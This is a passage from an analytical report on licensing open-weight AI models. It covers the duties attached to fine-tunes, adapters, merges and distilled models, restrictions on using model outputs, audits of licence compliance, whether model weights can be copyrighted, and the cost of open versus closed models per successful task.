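| Full fine-tune | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | Include the licence and Notice file, display "Built with Llama", start the name with "Llama", follow the use policy | Keep the notice; hosting and display conditions continue to apply |
| Adapter alone | Probably nothing | Start the name with "Llama"; the other duties are arguable | Probably nothing, but anyone who runs it with K3 must meet K3's conditions |
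| Quantised copy | Same as a full fine-tune | Same as a full fine-tune, though the naming rule is arguable | Same as a full fine-tune |
| Merge with another model | Same as a full fine-tune, plus the other model's terms | Same as a full fine-tune, plus the other model's terms | Same as a full fine-tune, plus the other model's terms |

An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, so it fits well within Apache's exclusion for separable works, and its maker can probably choose any licence for it. Llama's naming rule, however, depends on how someone made a model, not on what the file contains, and training an adapter for Llama involves running Llama. Whether an adapter counts as an "AI model" is debatable, but putting "Llama" at the start of its name takes almost no effort.

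Publishing only an adapter therefore reduces the developer's paperwork but doesn't change the user's obligations. If someone later merges the adapter into the base model and publishes the combined weights, the result is legally the same as a full fine-tune.

Quantising a model adds no authorship, so the result may not meet the Apache licence's definition of a derivative work. The same conditions apply either way, because they cover copies of the original, modified or not. But the person who quantised the model may have no rights of their own to license, and any licence label they choose should repeat the terms of the model they started from.

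Of the four, only merging can produce a model that nobody may publish. In the simplest kind of merge, the parents must have the same architecture, so they are usually fine-tunes of a common base. The base's terms then apply with or without the merge, and the parents' terms differ only in what the fine-tuners added. Most terms can be combined. If one parent allows any use and the other allows only research, the merged model is for research only.

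Two licences conflict when one requires what the other forbids. Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025) describes software licences, such as the GPL used for the Linux operating system, that require modified versions to carry the same terms. The GPL also bars anyone from adding restrictions when passing the work on. If a developer merges a fine-tune under the GPL with one that prohibits commercial use, the GPL requires the developer to let recipients use the result commercially, but the other licence forbids it.

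The developer can't fix this by choosing a third licence. The options are to get different terms from one of the fine-tuners, merge again without that fine-tuner's model, or keep the merged model in-house for non-commercial work, which the GPL allows because its conditions apply only to those who distribute copies.

### The R1 distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models along with R1. It made each one by fine-tuning an existing Qwen or Llama model on 800,000 samples it had curated with R1, so each derives from both that model and R1.

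DeepSeek's licence note on DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* page places the weights under the MIT licence and lists the models they derive from. Four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, derive from the Qwen2.5 series, whose licence was Apache 2.0. The 8-billion-parameter model derives from Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.3, each under Meta's licence for that version.

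Apache 2.0 let DeepSeek put its own terms on its derivative of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so MIT is a legitimate choice as long as Alibaba's licence and notices stay with the model. NVIDIA lists both MIT and Apache 2.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which is more accurate than listing either alone.

Suppose a software company fine-tunes the 32-billion-parameter model on insurance claims and sells copies to insurers. The company has to include DeepSeek's MIT notice, the Apache licence and any notices from Alibaba, and mark the files it changed. It can give the model any name that doesn't misuse a trademark, keep its training methods secret and prohibit customers from reselling the model.

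If the company starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead, it finds the same MIT label on DeepSeek's page. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, Willison (2025) called the label weird and wasn't sure it was compatible with the Llama licence. The MIT licence can cover DeepSeek's own contribution, but nothing in Meta's licence lets DeepSeek release the Llama part on those terms. Meta also requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B doesn't.

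The company would need to do the following in addition to keeping DeepSeek's notice:

- include Meta's agreement and a Notice file with a set line of attribution;
- display "Built with Llama" on its website or in the product or documentation;
- give the model a name such as "Llama-Claims-70B";
- follow Meta's acceptable use policy;
- cover Meta's losses if a third party makes a claim over the company's use or distribution of the model.

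The developer's customers also need to comply with Meta's terms. Those above the 700-million-user limit would have to ask Meta for a licence, unless they receive the model as part of an integrated end-user product. A finished claims application may therefore be easier to sell to a very large company than the weights alone.

The two models have the same teacher, fine-tuning data and label. A developer's duties differ between them only because DeepSeek started from different weights, which a model's name may not show. Willison found that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, offered all the distilled models as sizes of "deepseek-r1", with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named "deepseek-r1:14b". A developer who moves to a larger size for better answers could switch from Alibaba's terms to Meta's without noticing.

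R1's MIT licence is valid even though R1 was built on a model with stricter terms. According to the OSAI Index, that model, DeepSeek-V3, had a separate model licence. DeepSeek's older model licence allows derivatives to have different terms as long as they keep at least the same restrictions on use. DeepSeek could drop those restrictions for R1 because it had made both models and needed no one else's permission. An outside developer who had fine-tuned V3 under the older licence would have had to keep them.

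### Training data as a second line of descent

Training data can also affect what a developer may do with a model. If another model generated that data, the terms on that model's outputs matter even when the developer used none of its weights.

The terms on outputs are straightforward for the R1 distilled models because DeepSeek set them itself, and it announced with R1 that customers could use its API outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. Closed American developers have generally restricted such use. Henderson and Lemley collected terms from 2023 and 2024 and found that both OpenAI and Google (for Gemini) prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Microsoft's terms for Copilot were broader, prohibiting the use of outputs to create, train or improve "any other AI service".

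These differences affect ordinary fine-tuning projects. Suppose a company has a chatbot write 20,000 sample customer complaints and uses them to train a small model that sorts real ones by topic. The sorter hardly competes with OpenAI, so the clause quoted above probably allows it, but Microsoft's wording could prohibit it. Terms also change, so the company needs to check the version in force when it generated the data.

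Some open-weight licences have also restricted the use of outputs. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows the wording that changed in July 2024. Since Llama 3.1, developers may train other models on Llama's outputs if they follow the naming rule. The rule therefore applies even to a model that contains none of Llama's weights.

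The K3 licence doesn't restrict training other models on K3's outputs. But it doesn't define "derivative works", so it's unclear whether Moonshot would count a distilled model as one. The better reading is that a student model trained from other weights isn't a derivative work, because it copies none of K3's weights.

The terms can also depend on where a developer gets the model. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models, prohibits its customers from using the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with them. A company that downloads the weights from Hugging Face hasn't agreed to that restriction.

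### Whom output terms bind

Providers restrict the use of outputs mainly by contract. A customer agrees to the terms when opening an account, and the provider can close the account or sue for breach if the customer ignores them. Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms don't carry over to others who obtain the text. If a customer posts a million answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger hasn't agreed to anything with the provider.

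The same reasoning protects people further downstream. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's outputs, as the White House alleges, it may have broken Anthropic's terms, but a business that downloads K3 isn't a party to that agreement. Henderson and Lemley also think that other laws, such as those against computer intrusion or bypassing technical locks, are unlikely to help developers. The business still faces practical risks, such as government sanctions on Moonshot.

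The stranger in the example may well be a customer of the same provider, and so bound by its terms. OpenAI's 2023 terms refer to "output from the Services", not only to output that the customer personally requested. A developer with an OpenAI account who trains a competing model on someone else's ChatGPT transcripts could therefore breach their own agreement. Almost every developer has such an account, so few could rely on the defence that they never agreed to anything.

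Even the account holder may have a defence. Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on competing is harder to enforce than a ban on harmful uses, because competition law and the doctrine of copyright misuse may override it. When they wrote, no developer had gone to court over such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

### Alpaca, Vicuna, Dolly and MPT

In the spring of 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's original LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Stanford released it for academic research only. A business couldn't safely use it, because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to train competing models.

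Vicuna, from a team led by researchers at Berkeley, also started from LLaMA. The team trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website called ShareGPT. The team had not generated the text itself, but LLaMA's licence still applied. When Meta released Llama 2 that July, the team built a new version, Vicuna 1.5, on it. The Llama 2 licence from Meta (2023) allowed most commercial use and required anyone who passed on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Changing the base model solved the problem with the weights but did not resolve the question about the ChatGPT conversations.

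Databricks avoided both problems with Dolly 2.0. Its first Dolly model had used Alpaca's data. For the second, Databricks chose Pythia, a permissively licensed base model from the non-profit EleutherAI, and had its employees write about 15,000 prompts and answers. Dolly 2.0 was weaker than Vicuna, but a company could sell a product built on it without permission from Meta or OpenAI.

MosaicML trained its own base model, MPT-7B, from scratch, released it under Apache 2.0, and fine-tuned two assistants from it. MPT-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned partly on Dolly's hand-written data, and businesses could use it commercially. MPT-7B-Chat was fine-tuned partly on ShareGPT conversations and Alpaca's data, and MosaicML restricted it to non-commercial use. The two assistants had different terms because of their training data, unlike the R1 models, which shared a teacher but had different bases.

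In 2023, a developer who wanted good training examples without OpenAI's restrictions had to pay people to write them. Developers can now generate them more cheaply with DeepSeek-R1 or another strong model whose licence allows it.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to create the final model.

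According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on how much they knew about coding, how well they tracked a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they ran. It chose K2.5, continued pretraining it mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0 for K2.5.

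The K2.5 licence terms apply however much work a fine-tuner does, and Cursor clearly did a great deal. Composer 2 is a full fine-tune, meaning Cursor updated all the weights, so it is about as clear a case of a derivative work as there is. Under the public licence, a product built on a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it earns more than $20 million a month. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion the previous November, or over $80 million a month. Naming the base model in a technical report wouldn't satisfy the display requirement.

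Cursor may not have broken the licence. Willison (2026) quotes a statement posted on 20 March in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access to K2.5, through the hosting company Fireworks, as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". A rights holder can agree to different terms with a particular customer, and this agreement may have removed the display condition, but its contents aren't public. Another company that simply downloaded K2.5 and fine-tuned it couldn't rely on Cursor's agreement.

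The same project would be riskier with K3, because a company covered by the hosting clause would need Moonshot's agreement before selling even a fine-tuned coding tool.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used the same Kimi model as a source of training data. It trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5" to prepare it for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the compute. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported the use of Kimi data alongside the launch on 15 July.

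Willison notes that Inkling has an Apache 2.0 licence, and K2.5's licence doesn't appear to conflict with that. Inkling contains none of Kimi's weights, and the K2.5 licence places no conditions on training on the model's outputs. A business that fine-tunes Inkling therefore shouldn't have to display Moonshot's name, however large it grows.

Thinking Machines wrote "including" but didn't name the other models. If one of them had been Llama 3.1 or later, Meta's rule would have required a name like "Llama-Inkling". If Thinking Machines had obtained the Kimi data through a host with terms like those of Databricks, it would have broken its contract, because Inkling competes with Kimi. Nothing suggests that either happened, but a customer can't rule out either from the published account.

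Thinking Machines plans to avoid the issue with its next model, which will use a fully self-contained post-training process, according to *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling to Challenge Chinese Open Source Dominance*. This would make the model's lineage easier to document, but the company would give up a cheap way to start reinforcement learning.

### Checks before selling a fine-tuned model

A company that wants to sell a fine-tuned model should ideally do the first three of these checks before training, when it can still easily change the base model or the data.

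1. **Trace the weights.** Read the licence file for every model in the chain, back to one that a developer trained from scratch. For a merge, do this for each parent. Labels and names aren't enough, as the R1 models show.
2. **Trace the data.** Record which model generated each synthetic dataset, who held the account and what terms applied at the time. For a dataset from somebody else, ask for the same information. If nobody can supply it, consider generating a replacement with a model whose terms allow training.
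3. **Keep dated copies.** Save the licence that came with the exact version used. The rules changed between Llama 3 and 3.1 and between Kimi K2 and K3, and a web page may later show only the newest text.
4. **Compare the terms with the sales plan.** Selling downloads, selling API access and building the model into an application can trigger different conditions. Add up revenue and users across the whole group wherever the licence does, and check what would happen if a larger company bought the business.
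5. **Prepare the notices and the name.** Put the required licences and attributions in the package that customers receive, and settle the name before paying for a logo.
6. **Read the customer contract against the licences.** A seller can't promise an unrestricted right to sublicense a model that contains Llama. Apache 2.0 allows a seller to offer a warranty, but only at its own risk, and the seller must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.
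7. **Check the rules where customers are.** Extensive fine-tuning can make a company a regulated provider under EU law, and American bills aimed at Chinese models may also cover their derivatives.
8. **Get unclear points answered in writing.** Ask the developer whose licence is ambiguous, since the person who uploaded the latest fine-tune has no authority to interpret or waive someone else's terms.

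## Are licence terms followed, and can they be enforced?

Many developers skip even the easiest of these steps, passing on the licence text. Their legal risk is less clear, because courts haven't settled whether copyright covers model weights.

### Permissive labels without licence files

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, count a permissive release as valid only if it includes the full licence text and a copyright notice naming the rights holder. A label on the model's page doesn't meet this standard, because the licence text contains the permission and its conditions.

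The team started from the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. It kept those with at least one "like" and a declared training dataset, along with their base models, and searched GitHub for Python programs that load them. This produced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 28,724 of the chains, all three had a permissive licence label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). The team then ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on the files most likely to contain one. It counted a licence as present if at least 90% of the licence's text matched.

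| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 36 | 30 | 23 (2.3%) |
| Models | 4,077 | 171 | 197 | 132 (3.2%) |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 15,081 | 12,537 | 12,172 (74.2%) |

Large organisations did no better. Of the 462 models and datasets from the 15 verified Hugging Face organisations with the most followers, only 7 had both the text and the notice. Three came from Intel, three from Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 had both, probably because Hugging Face users normally declare the licence in the model's description, whereas GitHub users expect a separate licence file.

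A missing file does not prove misuse. Google can't infringe its own copyright by leaving a notice out of its own model, and a company that labels a model Apache 2.0 would struggle to sue people who relied on that label. Google's BERT, an older language model, fails the test because it names no copyright holder, even though it includes the full Apache text. But Apache 2.0 only requires users to keep notices that already exist. The team warns that the licence may not cover reuse at all if the licence text is missing. That risk is greatest when the uploader isn't the owner and has left out the owner's terms.

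The audit also found that, of 2,104 links between a properly documented model and an application, only 121 (5.75%) had the model's notice in the application. This too is weaker evidence of a breach than it seems, because the notice conditions in MIT and Apache 2.0 don't apply to an application that contains no copy of the model. The team found the applications by searching for code that loads a model by name, and such code usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs.

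### Licence drift from Hugging Face to GitHub

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of models with those of the programs that use them. They searched GitHub for code that loads any of 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes in April 2025, then checked each pair of licences against a table of compatible combinations. They flagged 128,568 of the 362,424 model-program pairs (35.5%) as incompatible.

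The share of links flagged as licence conflicts depends heavily on the compatibility table used. The European Commission's table flags 3.2%, and one from an earlier study flags 1.1%. The team's own table flags more, mostly because it counts a conflict when a program with a permissive licence uses a model with an AI-specific licence such as Llama's. The team does this because such licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. This pattern makes up 85% of the links the team's table flags, and without it the table would flag only 5.3% of all links.

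A programmer who puts an MIT licence on a repository is normally licensing their own code, not the Llama model that the code downloads, so they haven't necessarily broken any terms. The drift still puts users at risk, because someone who reads only the repository's licence could overlook Meta's terms. The team also found that changing the application's licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, though it would not help where a model was trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use.

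*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) finds at least one licence conflict in 52% of supply chains for software built on language models. Many of these conflicts involve missing licence information. About a quarter of those between models and datasets pair an Apache 2.0 model with a dataset that has no licence.

### Inferring missing licences and lineage

Auditors often can't compare licences because uploaders never stated them. In a January 2025 snapshot of 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, 188,976 had no stated licence and 167,089 had no stated method by which their makers had derived them. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, try to fill these gaps using each model's configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. Their method has four steps:

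1. List the names of the settings in the file, without their values, and add the tags from the model's page.
2. Turn the list into numbers, giving more weight to rare names and tags.
3. Train a classifier on models whose uploaders did supply the missing information.
4. Use the classifier to guess the licence or the method for the others.

The classifier works because changes to a model leave traces in the file. Quantisation adds its own settings, while fine-tuning often removes general text-generation settings and adds one for the new task. On 16,579 models held out of the training data, the classifier identified the method correctly 83.2% of the time and the licence 74.2%.

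The classifier relies on the parent model that the uploader declared and doesn't examine the weights, so it can't detect when an uploader hides the base model. If a licence is missing, the classifier estimates which one the uploader would probably have chosen, but that estimate doesn't license the model, because only the rights holder can grant a licence.

The team followed every path from an original model to its last descendant, recorded the licence at each step and removed repeats, so that Apache, Apache, MIT became Apache, MIT. It then checked each neighbouring pair for conflicts using eight rules. One rule flags a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use, and another flags Llama or Gemma terms followed by an ordinary software licence. Of the 250 distinct sequences based only on stated licences, 87 (34.8%) contained a conflict. With the guessed licences added,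 154 of 419 did (36.8%).

These percentages count each distinct sequence of licences once, whether it occurs once or thousands of times, so they don't mean that a third of models violate a licence. The common sequences are mostly harmless. In the data with guesses added, over 90% of paths either keep one licence throughout or switch between MIT and Apache 2.0, so the rules found conflicts in fewer than 10%. However, that 90% includes paths labelled only "other", about 10% of the total, which nobody can assess.

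Some of the flagged sequences are also lawful. The rules don't account for who owns the models, so they flag cases where a company releases a model for non-commercial use and later puts its own fine-tune under Apache 2.0. They also flag a permissive licence followed by the GPL, which the team describes as compatible.

### Licences of the 500 most popular models

The most popular models more often have an explicit licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found an explicit licence for 425 of them, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

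Some developers publish such a policy alongside a licence that doesn't support it. The 500 models include 96 from Alibaba's Qwen family, most of them under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but neither the model pages nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that the rights granted by Apache 2.0 are too broad to allow such restrictions.

They propose three changes:

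- **A safety card for each model.** It would name the upstream models, synthetic data and distillation that shaped the model, and describe how its safeguards fail in realistic misuse.
- **A standard template for acceptable use policies.** Developers currently write their own, and the prohibited uses vary widely.
- **A version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models.** It would refer to "Model" and "Output" instead of source and object code, grant rights beyond copyright, state whether outputs may train other models, add a section on data and include the use policy as an exhibit.

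The safety card would give auditors some of the lineage information they lack. Only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face have a declared base model and 7.1% have declared training data, according to Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit. The rewritten licence would no longer be permissive, because it would forbid certain uses. It would help enforcement only if it binds the user.

None of these audits can check compliance with the revenue thresholds that developers introduced in 2026, because a repository doesn't show how much a hosting company earns or whether it has signed a private agreement with Moonshot. Customers may know even less, since, as Yuskeselieva (2026) points out in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, cloud services hide the licence from the people using the model, although its legal obligations still apply.

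### Do developers own a copyright in weights?

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. People choose a model's training data, architecture and settings, but a training procedure calculates the weights. In August 2026, Chae and colleagues reported no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights and thought it unlikely that it does.

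The best argument for copyright protection of weights is their similarity to compiled software. US courts have protected compiled programs since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983, even though nobody types their ones and zeros. But unlike a compiled program, which is translated from code that a programmer wrote, weights aren't a translation of anything the developer wrote, and much of the text used to train them belongs to other people.

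Copyright also excludes procedures and methods. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as, in effect, the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) likewise argues that weights fall outside the rules on derivative works because they are functional rather than expressive. If so, fine-tuning a model would not infringe any copyright in its weights. McCabe adds that companies have nonetheless gained exclusive control over what their models learn.

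People whose work was used in training might have a better claim to copyright in the weights than the developer. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) compares training to compressing a file and argues that the weights could be a copy or derivative of the works used. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the pictures, but a Munich court held the same month that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If the Munich view prevails, an MIT licence from the developer can't waive the songwriters' rights. Neither ruling gives the developer its own copyright in the weights.

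Other laws might protect the developer's investment without requiring an author. Franceschelli and colleagues suggest that the European Union's special right for makers of databases could cover both original and fine-tuned weights. Only makers based in the EU can hold this right, so it could help Mistral but not Moonshot. Weights also may not qualify, because the law covers collections of independent items and a single weight means nothing without the rest.

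Developers may have more protection in China. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that a rival app had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of a Douyin model that turns people in videos into comic-book characters. But Douyin hadn't published its model, so a developer that gives its weights away might not get the same protection.

The doubt over copyright hurts developers, but it also helps users. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, a business needs no permission to copy them, so a missing licence file matters much less than it would if somebody did.

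### What *Jacobsen v. Katzer* means for models

Open-source software developers can enforce their licences largely because they own copyright in their code. Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the program's files in a commercial product without the attribution and description of changes that the licence required. A lower court treated these terms as promises, so breaking them was a breach of contract and not copyright infringement. In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that permission to copy the code depended on following the terms, so anyone who ignored them could be infringing copyright.

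The distinction between copyright and contract matters because a copyright owner can sue people it has never dealt with and ask a court to stop them. In a contract case over free software, the owner might struggle to show any financial loss. Courts elsewhere have enforced open-source terms too, as when the Paris Court of Appeal awarded substantial damages for GPL violations in *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024).

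*Jacobsen* would help Moonshot or Meta only if copyright covers the weights. Copyright generally covers the code and documentation that accompany a model, but Henderson and Lemley note that the software that runs the weights is usually easy to rewrite.

### Whom a licence binds as a contract

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which binds only those who agreed to the contract. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce a free program's terms against users who could download it without seeing that the terms existed. Many model pages offer downloads similarly. Meta has a stronger case against users who had to accept its terms before downloading Llama, but people can get re-uploaded copies without accepting them.

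Even in a valid contract, a term that forbids copying that copyright law allows may be unenforceable. Some US courts hold that federal copyright law overrides such terms, while others enforce them. A duty to pay or to display a name is probably more likely to be enforced than a bare ban on copying, because copyright law doesn't govern such duties.

Suppose a cloud company with $1 billion in revenue downloads Kimi K3 and sells access to it without the agreement that the licence requires. Moonshot would have several possible claims:

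| Legal basis | Whom Moonshot could pursue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Anyone who copies them outside the licence | The weights may have no copyright |
| Copyright in the accompanying code | Anyone who copies the code | The company can use other software |
| Contract | The company, if it accepted the terms | A download may not count as acceptance |
| Chinese unfair-competition law | Competitors within reach of Chinese courts | Moonshot published the weights itself |

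Trade secret law wouldn't help, because published weights are no longer secret. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real protection for weights, but that is true mainly of closed models and negotiated deals, where the developer knows who the other party is.

Developers have rarely tested whether these terms can be enforced. Henderson and Lemley noted in 2024 that image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always come with terms that forbid making sexual images of people without their consent. Many users have made such images anyway, but no developer had sued them by then. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used modified open models to make these images, but that suit did not require enforcing a model licence.

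Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. Under California's AI Transparency Act, providers must require licensees to keep the model's ability to mark its outputs as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. The Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, so this duty doesn't depend on copyright in the weights.

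### What a licensor can do without going to court

A developer can send a website a takedown notice asking it to remove a copy of a model. US law protects websites from copyright claims over their users' uploads if they act on these notices. In March 2023 Meta sent one to GitHub about a project that helped people download the leaked weights of its first LLaMA model. But if the uploader objects, the site can restore the material unless the developer sues, and the developer would then have to prove that it owns a copyright. A takedown notice also can't remove a copy that a company keeps on its own servers.

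Publicity is cheaper than legal action and can work even when the legal claim is weak, though it has little effect on companies that customers have never heard of. Questions from users led Cursor to name the model on which it built Composer 2. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten faced a public backlash in March 2026 over Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten had reportedly built the model on DeepSeek V3 and deleted the MIT licence file from the repository. If the report is accurate, this is much stronger evidence of a breach than the missing files in the audits, because Rakuten removed a file that DeepSeek had supplied.

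Moonshot can also refuse to work with hosts that ignore its licence and deny them the benefits it offers partners. A host that plans to offer Moonshot's next model as well as K3 has reason to stay on good terms with the company, whether or not a court would enforce K3's licence. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot in August despite the legal uncertainty.

All of these measures require the developer to discover the use first. If the suspected model's weights are public, an investigator can compare them with those of the base model. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the two sets stay very similar, whereas the weights of models trained separately from random starting points don't match. If the suspected model is available only through an API, the investigator must look for clues in its answers, such as unusual errors or the base model's name. Henderson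 and Lemley also mention research on detecting whether someone has cloned a model from its outputs.

A match shows where a model came from but not whether its maker had permission. For example, anyone who didn't know about Cursor's partnership with Moonshot could have thought Composer 2 breached Kimi K2.5's public licence.

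## When is an open-weight model good enough for commercial use?

A business that has settled the licence question still has to decide whether the model can do the work. Most tasks have a level of ability above which more adds little, so the average lag of several months behind closed models doesn't answer this. A model that already sorts customer emails into the right folder 99% of the time won't sort them noticeably better if its mathematical ability improves. If a model falls below the level a task needs, a low price doesn't help, because the company pays for the output and then has to redo the work.

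The lag therefore matters only for tasks that the best closed model can do and the best open-weight model can't. Mozilla tried to identify these tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. It concluded that both kinds of model could do tasks of under eight hours, only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither could do longer ones.

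These limits are rough, and newer models have probably raised both. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unattended work. But the estimate shows that only a narrow range of tasks requires a closed model, and that open models may be able to do a task in that range within months.

Many business tasks require much less ability than frontier models have. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes a tool for building apps, as saying that companies using frontier models for everything are "chartering a jet to cross the street". *Open and Closed* (RedMonk, 2026) reports that by late 2024 a DeepSeek model matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. By May 2026, even an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM scored 93%.

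Open-weight models still fall short on other tasks. Mozilla cites a test in which the model has to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, a difference that would matter to a law firm searching long case files. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

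### Cost per successful task

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists July 2026 prices per million output tokens of $50 for Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October at $10. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, so V4 now costs roughly $2 to $4 and is most expensive at peak hours.

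Some models write more than others to do the same job, which can reduce the saving from using a cheaper model. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on 50 security tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5, but its run cost $2, compared with $50 for Opus. For many businesses, the larger costs come from failed attempts and paying people to check the results.

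Suppose each attempt costs *t* in tokens and *h* in human checking, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the checker catches every failure and the company keeps trying until the model succeeds, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so:

cost per successful task = (*t* + *h*) / *p*

If fixing a software bug takes 100,000 output tokens per attempt, each attempt costs $5.00 with Fable and $1.50 with K3. If Fable succeeds 90% of the time and an engineer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, Fable costs ($5 + $10) / 0.9, or $16.67, per fixed bug. An attempt with K3 costs $11.50 including the review, so K3 is cheaper per fixed bug only if it succeeds more than 69% of the time (11.50 / 16.67).

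The table shows this break-even success rate for other models and other kinds of review.

| Cheaper model (token cost per attempt) | Free automatic check | Ten-minute review ($10) | One-hour review ($60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 ($1.50) | 27% | 69% | 85% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro ($1.00) | 18% | 66% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 at July's price ($0.09) | 2% | 61% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 at the new peak price ($0.40) | 7% | 62% | 84% |

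If software can check the result, a cheap model can fail most of the time and still cost less than an expensive one. If a person needs an hour to check it, even a free model would have to succeed 83% of the time to break even. Token prices hardly matter when a person reviews the work. DeepSeek's price rise more than quadrupled the token cost of an attempt but changes the break-even rate by only one or two percentage points.

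In general, the lower-priced model is the cheaper choice if it reduces the full cost of an attempt by a larger percentage than it reduces the success rate. RedMonk gives SWE-bench Verified scores of about 81% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 88% for Claude Opus 4.7, so DeepSeek's success rate is 8% lower. If DeepSeek saved $4.60 per attempt over Opus, as it does over Fable in the example, it would remain the cheaper choice until the review took about 53 minutes.

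The example leaves out the cost of input tokens, and three of its assumptions favour the cheaper model:

- **Equal length.** If K3 needed 1.5 times as many tokens as Fable, its break-even rate with a ten-minute review would rise from 69% to 73.5%.
- **Perfect checking.** If the engineer missed one failure in ten, and each missed failure cost $500 on top of redoing the task, the break-even rate would rise from 69% to 85%.
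- **Independent retries.** A bug that is too hard for K3 will probably defeat it every time. The company could instead give K3 one attempt and pass its failures to Fable. The break-even rate is still 69% by the same arithmetic, though in practice it would be somewhat higher, because the bugs K3 fixes are mostly easy ones that Fable would also have fixed cheaply.

A company can estimate each model's success rate by running it on the company's own past tasks. Fifty tasks are too few for a close decision, since a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the margin is about 6 points.

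### Who uses open-weight models

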